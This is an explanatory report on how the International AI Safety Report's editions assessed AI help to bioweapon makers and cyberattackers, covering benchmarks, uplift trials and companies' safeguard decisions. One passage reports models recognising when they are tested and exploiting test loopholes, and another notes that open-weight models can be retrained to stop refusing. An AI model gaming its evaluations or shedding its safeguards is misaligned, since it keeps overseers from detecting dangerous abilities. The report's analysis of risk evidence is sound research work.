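# What the International AI Safety Report concludes about AI's help to bioweapon makers and cyberattackers

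## What the report is and what each edition concluded

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring survey of research on general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. The report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, covers what such AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. Two of those risks are that people will use AI to help them make biological weapons or break into computer systems. The writers' concern about both has grown since 2024, though less evenly than a quick comparison of the editions would suggest.

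### Origin, authorship and review

The report began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where the countries present, the European Union and the United Nations agreed to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British government agreed that the scientists writing the report would have complete independence.

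The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. It drew on 75 experts and about six months of work. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 and drew on 96 experts. Bengio then judged that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, and began to issue short Key Updates between editions. The First Key Update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards a month later. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, ahead of a summit in India, and uses evidence from before December 2025.

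More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, under Bengio and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl. Outside specialists read early drafts. A full draft then went for review to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior advisers including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and to companies and civil society organisations. The writers adopt the comments they think appropriate.

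Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, though the edition still cited company research. He then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers in January 2025, and OpenAI joined them in 2026.

Bengio has final responsibility for the text, but every edition carries a disclaimer that it should not be taken as his view or that of any other contributor or supporting government. The writers describe safeguards and the difficulties that policymakers face, but do not recommend policies. They came closest to doing so in the conclusion of the interim edition, where they wrote that the precautionary principle "implies an urgent need" to build consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

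The United States had a member on the panel for the first two editions, Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. The panel list in the February 2026 edition has 29 countries, the same as a year earlier except that the United States is missing. The edition contains no explanation for the change. Researchers at American universities still wrote and advised, and American AI companies still reviewed the draft.

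### Uplift and the evidence dilemma

Much of the argument about biological weapons concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with a baseline, usually the internet alone. Researchers measure uplift by giving people the same task with and without AI and comparing the results. The baseline matters because much of what an AI system can tell a would-be attacker is already public. A model might answer every question in a microbiology textbook and give no uplift, if a person with a search engine would have got equally far. Public information can still provide uplift if the model saves someone weeks of searching or explains a step that a novice would have misunderstood.

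Measuring uplift does not settle how dangerous it is. The 2024 interim edition noted that the methods were still new. Researchers were unsure whether statistical significance was a good test of a model's risk, and they had no agreed way to determine how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

Governments face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", because AI can improve faster than anybody can study its effects. The January 2025 edition explained that a government that acts on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while one that waits for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, or find that it is too late to reduce the risk at all. As a mild example of sudden change, it cited cheating with AI in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. The 2026 edition restated the dilemma with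 a stronger warning about acting early, since early measures might become entrenched without working, or might even do harm.

The January 2025 edition also describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In one, new evidence of a risk triggers safeguards that a company or government has set in advance. In the other, a developer must produce evidence that a model is safe before releasing it.

The dilemma is especially difficult for biological weapons, because a researcher who ran a realistic experiment on AI and weapons development, or published the results, could break national security law or an international treaty.

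### The wording, edition by edition

The table shows the central wording on the two risks from each full or interim edition and from the First Key Update. The Second Key Update covers safeguards and does not assess either risk separately.

| Edition | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Bengio | AI systems "do not present a clear current threat" | "no substantial evidence yet" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks that could tip the balance towards attackers |
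| January 2025, Bengio | AI is "lowering some barriers" to weapons development, for novices and experts | "growing but currently limited risks" |
| October 2025, Bengio and colleagues | AI "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", on evidence that is "limited and contested" | AI "could make it cheaper and faster to execute large-scale cyberattacks" |
| February 2026, Bengio and colleagues | Developers "could not exclude the possibility" that new models could assist novices | "strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI" |

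The biology column shows growing concern from row to row, but its four phrases address different questions. The May 2024 edition considered whether AI posed a threat then. Few studies were available, and it described the evidence as mixed and future threats as hard to rule out. The January 2025 edition discussed barriers to making bioweapons. Its assessment had changed because of test results. Expert evaluators often preferred plans from OpenAI's o1 model to those written by people with doctorates, and OpenAI had raised its own rating of the model's biological risk from low to medium. The edition still called the practical value of such plans to novices uncertain.

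The February 2026 wording reflects developers' uncertainty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three companies identified in the Second Key Update, added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. This is weaker than a finding that the models do help, but it shifts the burden of proof. In 2024 the lack of clear evidence that models helped was treated as mildly reassuring, whereas by 2026 the inability to rule out such help had become a reason for precaution.

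The First Key Update also states the risk more loosely in its summary, which says in the present tense that AI was "uplifting both biological and cyber threats". Its biology section goes no further than "could soon assist", and notes that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication. The biology section's wording fits the evidence better.

On cyberattacks, the report's focus shifted from what AI might do to how people are using it. The interim edition found that AI could manage simple exercises, such as hacking a very insecure website, but failed at attacks that needed several steps. The January 2025 edition concluded that AI could handle tasks of low and medium complexity, and reported that state-sponsored groups were exploring it as a way to survey targets. The February 2026 edition judged the evidence of active use to be strong, but said it was unclear whether AI had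 made attacks more numerous or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

No edition has settled the question behind the 2024 wording either, which is whether AI favours attackers over defenders. The January 2025 edition said it would if AI automated the tasks an attack needs without automating the matching defences, or if attackers got the best systems while some defenders went without. It gave hospitals as one example of a defender that might fall behind, because they lack money and their networks mix old and new equipment. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave an argument for each side. An attacker needs to find only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and repair them all. But an attacker usually has to carry out several actions in turn, and each gives the defender a chance to notice. The February 2026 edition still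 treated the outcome as uncertain.

### Changes of scope, and a late note on o3

The wording changed partly because the report's coverage changed. The interim edition does not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, citing too little scientific work on them. The January 2025 edition added chemical weapons. The phrase about "lowering some barriers" covers chemical and biological weapons together, so it is not directly comparable with the 2024 sentence, which was about biology alone. Nuclear and radiological weapons received only a short mention, on the grounds that AI seemed less likely to widen access to them because the materials are so hard to obtain. The 2026 edition still notes that evaluators had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones.

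The definition of "general-purpose" AI also changed slightly, which affects biology more than cyber security. The 2024 edition discussed protein-design tools mainly as narrow AI, which does one job and falls outside the report's focus. The January 2025 edition counted broadly capable models trained on scientific data as general-purpose. These included AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, which researchers had adapted to many other tasks. The 2025 edition acknowledged that AI researchers and biologists disagree about where the line falls.

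In February 2026 Bengio made a larger change, narrowing the whole report to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argued that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The new edition dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright but kept cyberattacks and biological weapons. These were two of the 13 risks with their own sections in January 2025, and two of eight a year later, so they are more prominent in the later edition partly because it covers fewer risks.

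The January 2025 edition covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Between that date and publication, OpenAI shared early test results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a Chair's note about them at the front. The results were much stronger than those of any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and included a breakthrough on one test that Bengio had thought out of reach. He noted that earlier advances in science and programming had brought more evidence of cyber and biological risks, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the experts wrote their assessments. He also said that o3's real-world effects were still unknown, and that no information confirmed or ruled out major new risks.

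The opening summaries of both the cyber and the biology sections have footnotes pointing to this note. The Chair was therefore warning, on the day the report appeared, that its verdicts of "growing but currently limited risks" and "lowering some barriers" might already be out of date. The warning was sound for biology, since o3 outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures in a test that Bengio and colleagues cite in 2026.

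### Disagreement among the experts

The interim edition ends with an annex called "Differing views". After the secretariat showed the advisory panel a near-final text, members who still disagreed could ask to have their objections recorded there. Only one of the panel's 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, has an entry. He found the general tone too negative and thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also asked that later editions assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and he called the absence of human rights assessments a significant omission. None of his objections is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

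The short annex does not show near-unanimity, because the contributors to the interim edition wrote that they continued to disagree on questions "minor and major", and the annex was open only to the panel, not to the writers or senior advisers. Neither of the full editions has such an annex. Disagreement appears in the running text instead, in phrases such as "some experts argue". The biology section of the February 2026 edition uses that phrase for both sides. It says that some experts argue that novices still face serious obstacles in getting equipment and regulated materials and in carrying out complex procedures, and elsewhere that some experts argue that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does.

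The two positions are compatible, since a task can become easier and remain very hard. Experts disagree about how much the added ease matters, and for whom. In October 2025 Bengio and colleagues described "significant debate" over whether current systems would substantially assist realistic threat actors. In 2026 they described another debate, over whether AI mainly makes skilled people more efficient or opens the field to people with little prior knowledge. These descriptions don't indicate how many experts hold each view, and a reader who wants to know who they are has to follow the references.

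### Evidence from AI companies

Many of those references carry an asterisk. In the interim edition's reference list, an asterisk marks a work published by an AI company, or a preprint (a paper that has not been through peer review) with at least half of its authors from an AI company. The First Key Update uses the same rule, except that the company must be for-profit.

In the February 2026 edition, the asterisks are concentrated on the statements that attract the most notice. All four references for the use of AI by state-linked groups have one. So do all five for the decisions to release models with extra safeguards against weapons development, as is natural, since the companies made those decisions. The one uplift study that the writers describe as finding substantial help with bioweapons-related tasks is also a company's. The three references for the view that material and practical barriers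 still hold novices back have no asterisk, and neither does the virology test.

This reliance is hard to avoid because a company can see how people use its systems and can test a model before anyone else has it. The company may also benefit from a frightening result, which can advertise a powerful product, or from a reassuring one, which can make a release easier. An asterisk is therefore a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere, but it does not show which way a result might be biased.

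A source without an asterisk isn't necessarily independent either. Authors' affiliations are checked only for preprints, so a journal paper by company scientists can go unmarked. For example, the *Nature* article on AlphaFold 3, by scientists at Google DeepMind and a sister company, has no asterisk in the interim edition's list. In January 2025 the writers described the underlying problem as an information gap: companies often share little about their systems, especially before release, and give both commercial and safety reasons for this. Outsiders then have few ways to check what the companies report.

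## Tests of what AI systems know and can do

Much of the evidence behind the report's conclusions comes from tests of AI systems. Researchers give a model questions or tasks and compare its results with those of earlier models or human experts. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring different models. These tests cost less than experiments on people, and they don't require anyone to handle a pathogen or break into a stranger's network. But a model may contribute more or less to a real attack than its performance under test conditions suggests.

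### OpenAI's biology tests of o1

The biology figures for o1 that Bengio gave in January 2025 all came from OpenAI itself. Evaluators rated o1's plans for reproducing known biological threats above those of experts with doctorates 72% of the time. In another test, evaluators preferred o1's laboratory instructions to those of PhD holders 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4's. An evaluator who saw no difference would choose each side about half the time, so GPT-4's instructions were already roughly level with the experts' and o1's were clearly ahead.

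o1 was also better at finding mistakes in laboratory plans, with accuracy rising from 57% to 73%. The sharpest rise was on questions about the release of biological weapons. GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, answered 15% of them correctly, and o1 answered 80% four months later.

An evaluator may prefer one set of instructions over another even if neither would work. When Bengio wrote, nobody had published a test of how well novices did laboratory work under a model's guidance. o1 also left out important safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so an evaluator could prefer instructions that would injure the person who followed them. OpenAI assessed whether o1 would help experts but not whether it would help novices. The company reported scores of 100% on simulated mass-production tasks and 80% on simulated delivery tasks, but without details of the tests, Bengio could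 not tell how well they captured the practical difficulties.

### The virology troubleshooting test

Bengio and colleagues (2026) cite a result in which o3 outperformed 94% of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Researchers built the test to measure how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Some of the knowledge it covers is tacit, meaning practical skill that people usually gain by working in a laboratory rather than by reading.

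Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) built a test of 322 questions, many of which involve pictures as well as text. They report in *Virology Capabilities Test* that experts scored 22.1% on average.

The experts got about four in five of those questions wrong, so a model could outscore nearly all of them and still answer most of the questions wrong. The result still matters because an untrained would-be attacker is unlikely to have a virologist to ask, and even a virologist would often have no answer. But a novice may be unable to tell the model's good advice from the bad, which an expert is better placed to do.

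The same caution applies to a chart in the 2026 edition, which plots the best models' biology and chemistry scores as a percentage of the expert score. It uses results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the best models are near or above 100% on a range of benchmarks. If experts scored 22% on a test and a model scored 44%, such a chart would show the model at 200%, even though it got most of the questions wrong.

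### Surveys of specialised biological tools

Biologists also use AI tools trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins, and these tools have improved quickly too. According to Bengio, the best accuracy at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, which include medicines and chemical weapons, rose from 42% to 90% during 2024. In 2025 researchers used one such model to generate from scratch a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Designs from these tools often fail, so somebody still has to make and test them.

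Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys of how freely people can get such tools. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about 14% of the highest-performing tools were both. The research group Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

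The 3% figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because it covers every tool in the survey, and a missing safeguard matters little on a tool that nobody could use to do harm. The finding that some tools combine high misuse potential with open access is more worrying, but it rests on the surveyors' judgement, not on a trial in which somebody tried to misuse them. Developers are now adding chat interfaces that let people without training operate some of the tools, and there is little research on how much difference this makes.

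### Cyber benchmarks and contests

Researchers can test cyber skills more directly than biological ones, because they can let a model attack a copy of vulnerable software. In January 2025, Bengio reported that o1 had detected 79% of the vulnerabilities in a test based on the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, while GPT-4o had detected 21%. One of the three researchers who ran the test, Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, was also a member of the report's writing group.

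Models did much worse in capture-the-flag exercises, in which entrants find and exploit planted weaknesses to reach hidden text. On Cybench, a benchmark of professional-level exercises, the best score rose from 10% in March 2024 to 17.5% in June. Without guidance, models solved no task that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. On OpenAI's set of high-school-level exercises, scores rose from 20% to 43%.

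The gap between 79% and 17.5% exists partly because the tasks differ. A model looking for flaws in source code can see the whole program. To break into a system, it usually has to explore without seeing the system's inner workings, adapt as it learns more, and get several steps right in a row. Bengio noted that a single wrong character can make an attack fail.

By February 2026 the best scores had risen on several cyber benchmarks, but results still varied widely with the difficulty of the task. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which in the company's own tests finished in the top 3% of picoCTF, a high-school contest, but solved nothing in PlaidCTF, a professional one.

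*GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the hardest of the elite contests it entered in 2025, ahead of 93% of the human competition and one place behind the team ranked third in the world. This does not conflict with the zero in PlaidCTF, because the model and the contest were both different. The two results show that the zero was not a general limit on AI that year and that one contest can establish little about what AI in general cannot do.

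### The claim that one agent found 77% of vulnerabilities

The summary box at the start of the 2026 edition's cyber section reports a more impressive contest result, in which an AI agent in "one premier cyber competition" found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software and placed in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. The main text gives the 77% figure only for the DARPA challenge, credits it to one AI system, and doesn't mention 400 teams.

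The box treats two contests as one, and both passages credit one system with the combined result of seven. Seven teams reached the DARPA final in 2025, all with autonomous AI systems. DARPA reported in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) that these systems together found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted, or 77% of the 70 it first gave as the total. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research went into one of the finalists' systems, also describes the 77% as the collective result of all seven. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the result to 86%.

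The best single system found fewer flaws. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, lists 43 flaws for the team's system out of the original 70, or 61%. That would be about 68% of the corrected total. The 2026 edition cites this report as one of its two sources for the 77% figure.

The ranking among 400 teams matches a different event, which the AI safety group Palisade Research held with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) report that 403 teams registered and that the best AI agent came 20th, just inside the top 5%. The box cites no source for the ranking, but the 2026 edition refers to this paper elsewhere in the section.

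| | DARPA final | AI vs. Humans contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 7 AI systems | 403 registered teams, mostly human |
| Task | Find and repair flaws in real open-source software | Solve 20 cryptography and reverse-engineering puzzles |
| Best result by a single AI entrant | 43 planted flaws found | 19 puzzles solved, 20th place |

The error gives readers the false impression that one AI agent beat hundreds of human teams at finding flaws in real software. The human teams were solving puzzles, and many were hardly competing. Only 158 teams solved any, and among those the best AI agent was in the top 13%. The error does not undermine the broader conclusion that AI is good at finding software flaws, since the corrected collective figure is higher than 77%.

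The DARPA figures also overstate what language models did on their own. The finalists' systems combined language models with older methods, above all fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran fuzzing without any language model on the same 63 flaws, under laboratory conditions, and found 34 of them. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

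Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to the language models. The models were most useful when they could inspect a recent change to the code, or when an input had to satisfy complicated rules before it reached the flaw.

Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use in the final, far more than a casual attacker would spend. To prove a flaw, a system only had to produce an input that triggered it, such as one that crashed the program. It did not have to take control of the program or steal anything. The organisers gave more points for repairs than for discoveries, and the systems repaired 43 of the planted flaws. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The contest is therefore equally good evidence that AI can help find weaknesses and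 that defenders can use it to fix them.

### How scores can overstate or understate danger

Many cyber benchmarks use code and exercises from public sites such as GitHub, and people post tutorials and solutions online. Bengio warned that a model may score well because its training data included the answers. The DARPA organisers reduced this problem by writing most of their planted flaws by hand.

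High scores can also mislead because most tests cover one skill at a time. An attacker has to choose a target, get in, move through the network and avoid detection, and a model that does well at one of these may fail at the whole sequence. Bengio and colleagues describe models that ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done or could not recover from simple errors. Models that do well when given a program's source code also do not reliably do as well without it.

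Other weaknesses make scores too low. A benchmark usually counts an attack that almost works as a failure, although a person with moderate experience could often finish it. Cyber operations usually combine people and AI, so a test of the model alone does not measure what they could do together.

Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. Researchers call the effort to do so elicitation, and it includes giving the model better instructions, suitable tools and more attempts. Petrov and Volkov give two examples of how much elicitation can matter. Meta reported success rates of 5% and 24% on two kinds of memory flaw, and Google's Project Zero raised them to 100% and 76% with simple changes to the software around the model. A team at Palisade spent five weeks on a set of capture-the-flag tasks and reached 92% with GPT-4o, where earlier researchers had reported at most 40%.

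Palisade's own entries show the same effect in reverse. Its agent built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, solved 19 of the 20 puzzles in the March 2025 contest. A week later, it solved 5 of 62 in a larger contest. The software that connected the model to that contest could not work properly with outside machines, which about two-thirds of the tasks required. Another team's agent solved 20 of the same 62.

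System failures also lowered some of the DARPA scores. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the gap between teams. The two systems that took second and third place largely stopped scoring partway through, and another team lost most of its points for repairs because of an error in submitting them. A low score might therefore reflect a failure such as running out of disk space rather than a lack of ability.

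These examples show that a low score is weak evidence of safety, because someone else may get much more out of the same model. A high score is stronger evidence of ability, but only in the skill tested and only if the model had not seen the answers. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

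The biology tests are harder to interpret, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether these tests overstate or understate the risk. Companies report their results in varying detail and withhold some because they are sensitive. Most evaluations also examine one AI tool at a time, while a real project might use several.

### Testing in late 2026

The scores above come from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what AI systems can do in late 2026.

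A more recent example, from November 2026, is the testing of Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes separate evaluations for biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber offence. An outside firm, Irregular, also assessed the model's cyber abilities before release.

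Reflection's main safety figure is that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over many kinds of harm, while complying with 81.5% of harmless ones. The 88.9% figure does not measure how much Beam could help if it complied with a harmful request. This limitation matters more for an open-weight model than for one available only through a company's website, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing.

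## Experiments on people, and companies' decisions, about biological weapons

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model's help, whereas a benchmark tests the model alone. Researchers recruit people with similar skills and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. The assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Ideally, graders don't know which group produced the work.

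### Why small trials are hard to read

Suppose a trial has 10 people in each group, and 2 succeed with the internet alone while 4 succeed with AI. Even if AI made no difference, and the same six people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put four or more of them in the AI group about 31% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time, so they would report no significant effect even though the success rate was twice as high with AI.

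They could not conclude that AI was useless, though. Even if AI doubled each person's chance of success, from 20% to 40%, the AI group would do no better than the internet group in more than a fifth of trials this small. Researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

### Planning studies by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic

Neither of the two best-known studies of 2024 found a statistically significant effect. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, had 12 teams of three people plan a fictional attack. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the viability of the plans did not differ significantly with and without AI. Teams using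 one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored slightly higher. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests, so the study measured the help available with the safeguards of the time in place.

OpenAI's early-warning study gave participants a research version of GPT-4 to avoid refusals. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on tasks from several stages of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

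Bengio and colleagues caution that these early studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that better models soon made them outdated. They contrast these studies with a 2025 Anthropic trial in which, they say, AI without the relevant safeguards gave "substantial assistance". Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, average scores were 25% for the internet-only group and 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4.

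That is a large difference, but each group had only about ten people, and the score was for a written plan. A plan that earns most of the marks can still fail because of one wrong step. The trial is good evidence that Claude Opus 4 helped people plan, but much weaker evidence that it would have helped them make anything.

### The laboratory trial

When the 2026 edition appeared, its writers were still waiting for a trial that would test laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had announced in *Latest from the FMF* that it was funding the trial with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published the results later that month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

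The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

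The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The trial had many more participants than the invented example above, but so few succeeded that it ran into the same difficulty. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

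Other measures gave some sign of modest help. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. These findings deserve less weight than the main one, because the team devised the pooled analysis after the trial, when it knew how few people had finished. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports only "some confidence there was not a large effect", which seems right.

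Even so, the result surprised biology experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), who had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

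### Why AI didn't help more in the laboratory

One explanation is that text teaches manual skill poorly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. The AI group's opinion of AI fell between weeks two and eight, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose pieces of DNA on a computer before joining them in the laboratory. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested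 several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method, and counting only them, the success rate at the laboratory step was as high as 41%.

The people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work, so 41% is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial is therefore a weak guide to what a novice could do with the models of late 2026. Only another trial could show whether better advice would raise the success rate considerably or bring more people to a manual step that they cannot do.

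### Novices working at a computer

A second trial, also from February 2026, gave a much clearer result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI.

The AI group was about three and a half times as accurate as the comparison group, but it still got more than four in five answers wrong. The researchers describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On one set of problems, about a long virology task, AI made no significant difference. The researchers suspect this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If so, much of AI's benefit on such a task may come from finding the right source.

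In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues went further than this evidence supports. They wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, though larger studies were needed to confirm it. The larger studies support this for planning and for problems solved on a computer, but have not confirmed it for the laboratory work that making a biological weapon also requires.

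### The companies' decisions of 2025

In 2025, before any of the 2026 results were available, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each applied extra safeguards because of biological risk. Each has a written policy that ties such safeguards to a level of dangerous ability. The safeguards include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers.

The three companies had slightly different reasons for their decisions. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking as having "High" capability, which under its policy means they could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". It called this a precaution and acknowledged that it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the company's threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early-warning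 alert, which the company designed to go off before a model reaches the critical level.

When a company "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices, it had failed to show that the model was safe. This can happen because the model is dangerous or because the tests are too weak to tell. A company that ran no tests could truthfully say the same. For a few years, companies could argue that their models were safe because the models knew less biology than experts. METR points out that this argument stopped working once models began to outscore experts. No equally simple argument replaced it.

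These companies now had to show that a model was safe before releasing it without the extra restrictions.

### For and against the precaution

The argument for acting early is mostly that trials and safeguards take too long. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that waited for a trial to show danger would have none ready. Acting early is also easier to reverse, since a company can loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary but can't undo an epidemic.

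However, the filters sometimes block legitimate scientists, and that problem will grow as AI becomes more useful in medicine. Companies may also never be able to satisfy a rule that requires them to exclude a danger, since no trial can prove that a risk is zero. And filters on one company's service do little to reduce the risk from open-weight models.

The laboratory trial also supports the critics, because the AI group did no better on the main measure even though it had Claude Opus 4 throughout and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, both without classifiers. But the companies could not have known that in advance, and the trial did not test planning, where Anthropic had found its large effect. The precaution was reasonable as a temporary measure. It becomes harder to defend if companies keep it indefinitely without paying for the trials that might show whether they need it. Active Site's trial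 cost $1.9 million, and Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year.

### Do materials and practical skill still stop novices?

Bengio and colleagues cite three works for the view that serious barriers remain: Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), an article by Revill and Jefferson on tacit knowledge (2014), and *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin and colleagues (2025). The two from 2014 can explain why weapons programmes found the work hard, but they could not test whether AI makes it easier because they predate modern language models by years.

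The report cites Rose and colleagues (2024) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Its discussion of safeguards also cites Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). People on both sides of the dispute helped write the 2026 edition. Richard Moulange co-wrote the paper by Rose and colleagues, while Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper and Sayash Kapoor co-wrote the one by Peppin and colleagues.

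Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak object to treating it as one thing. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, but needs years of experience to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

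The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group grew cells successfully, which the organisers had expected to be hard for beginners because it needs tacit skill. But only nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, and they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials supplied. The trial did not test whether novices could obtain equipment and regulated materials. This barrier may matter more as AI's advice improves, because good advice does not provide the equipment or materials.

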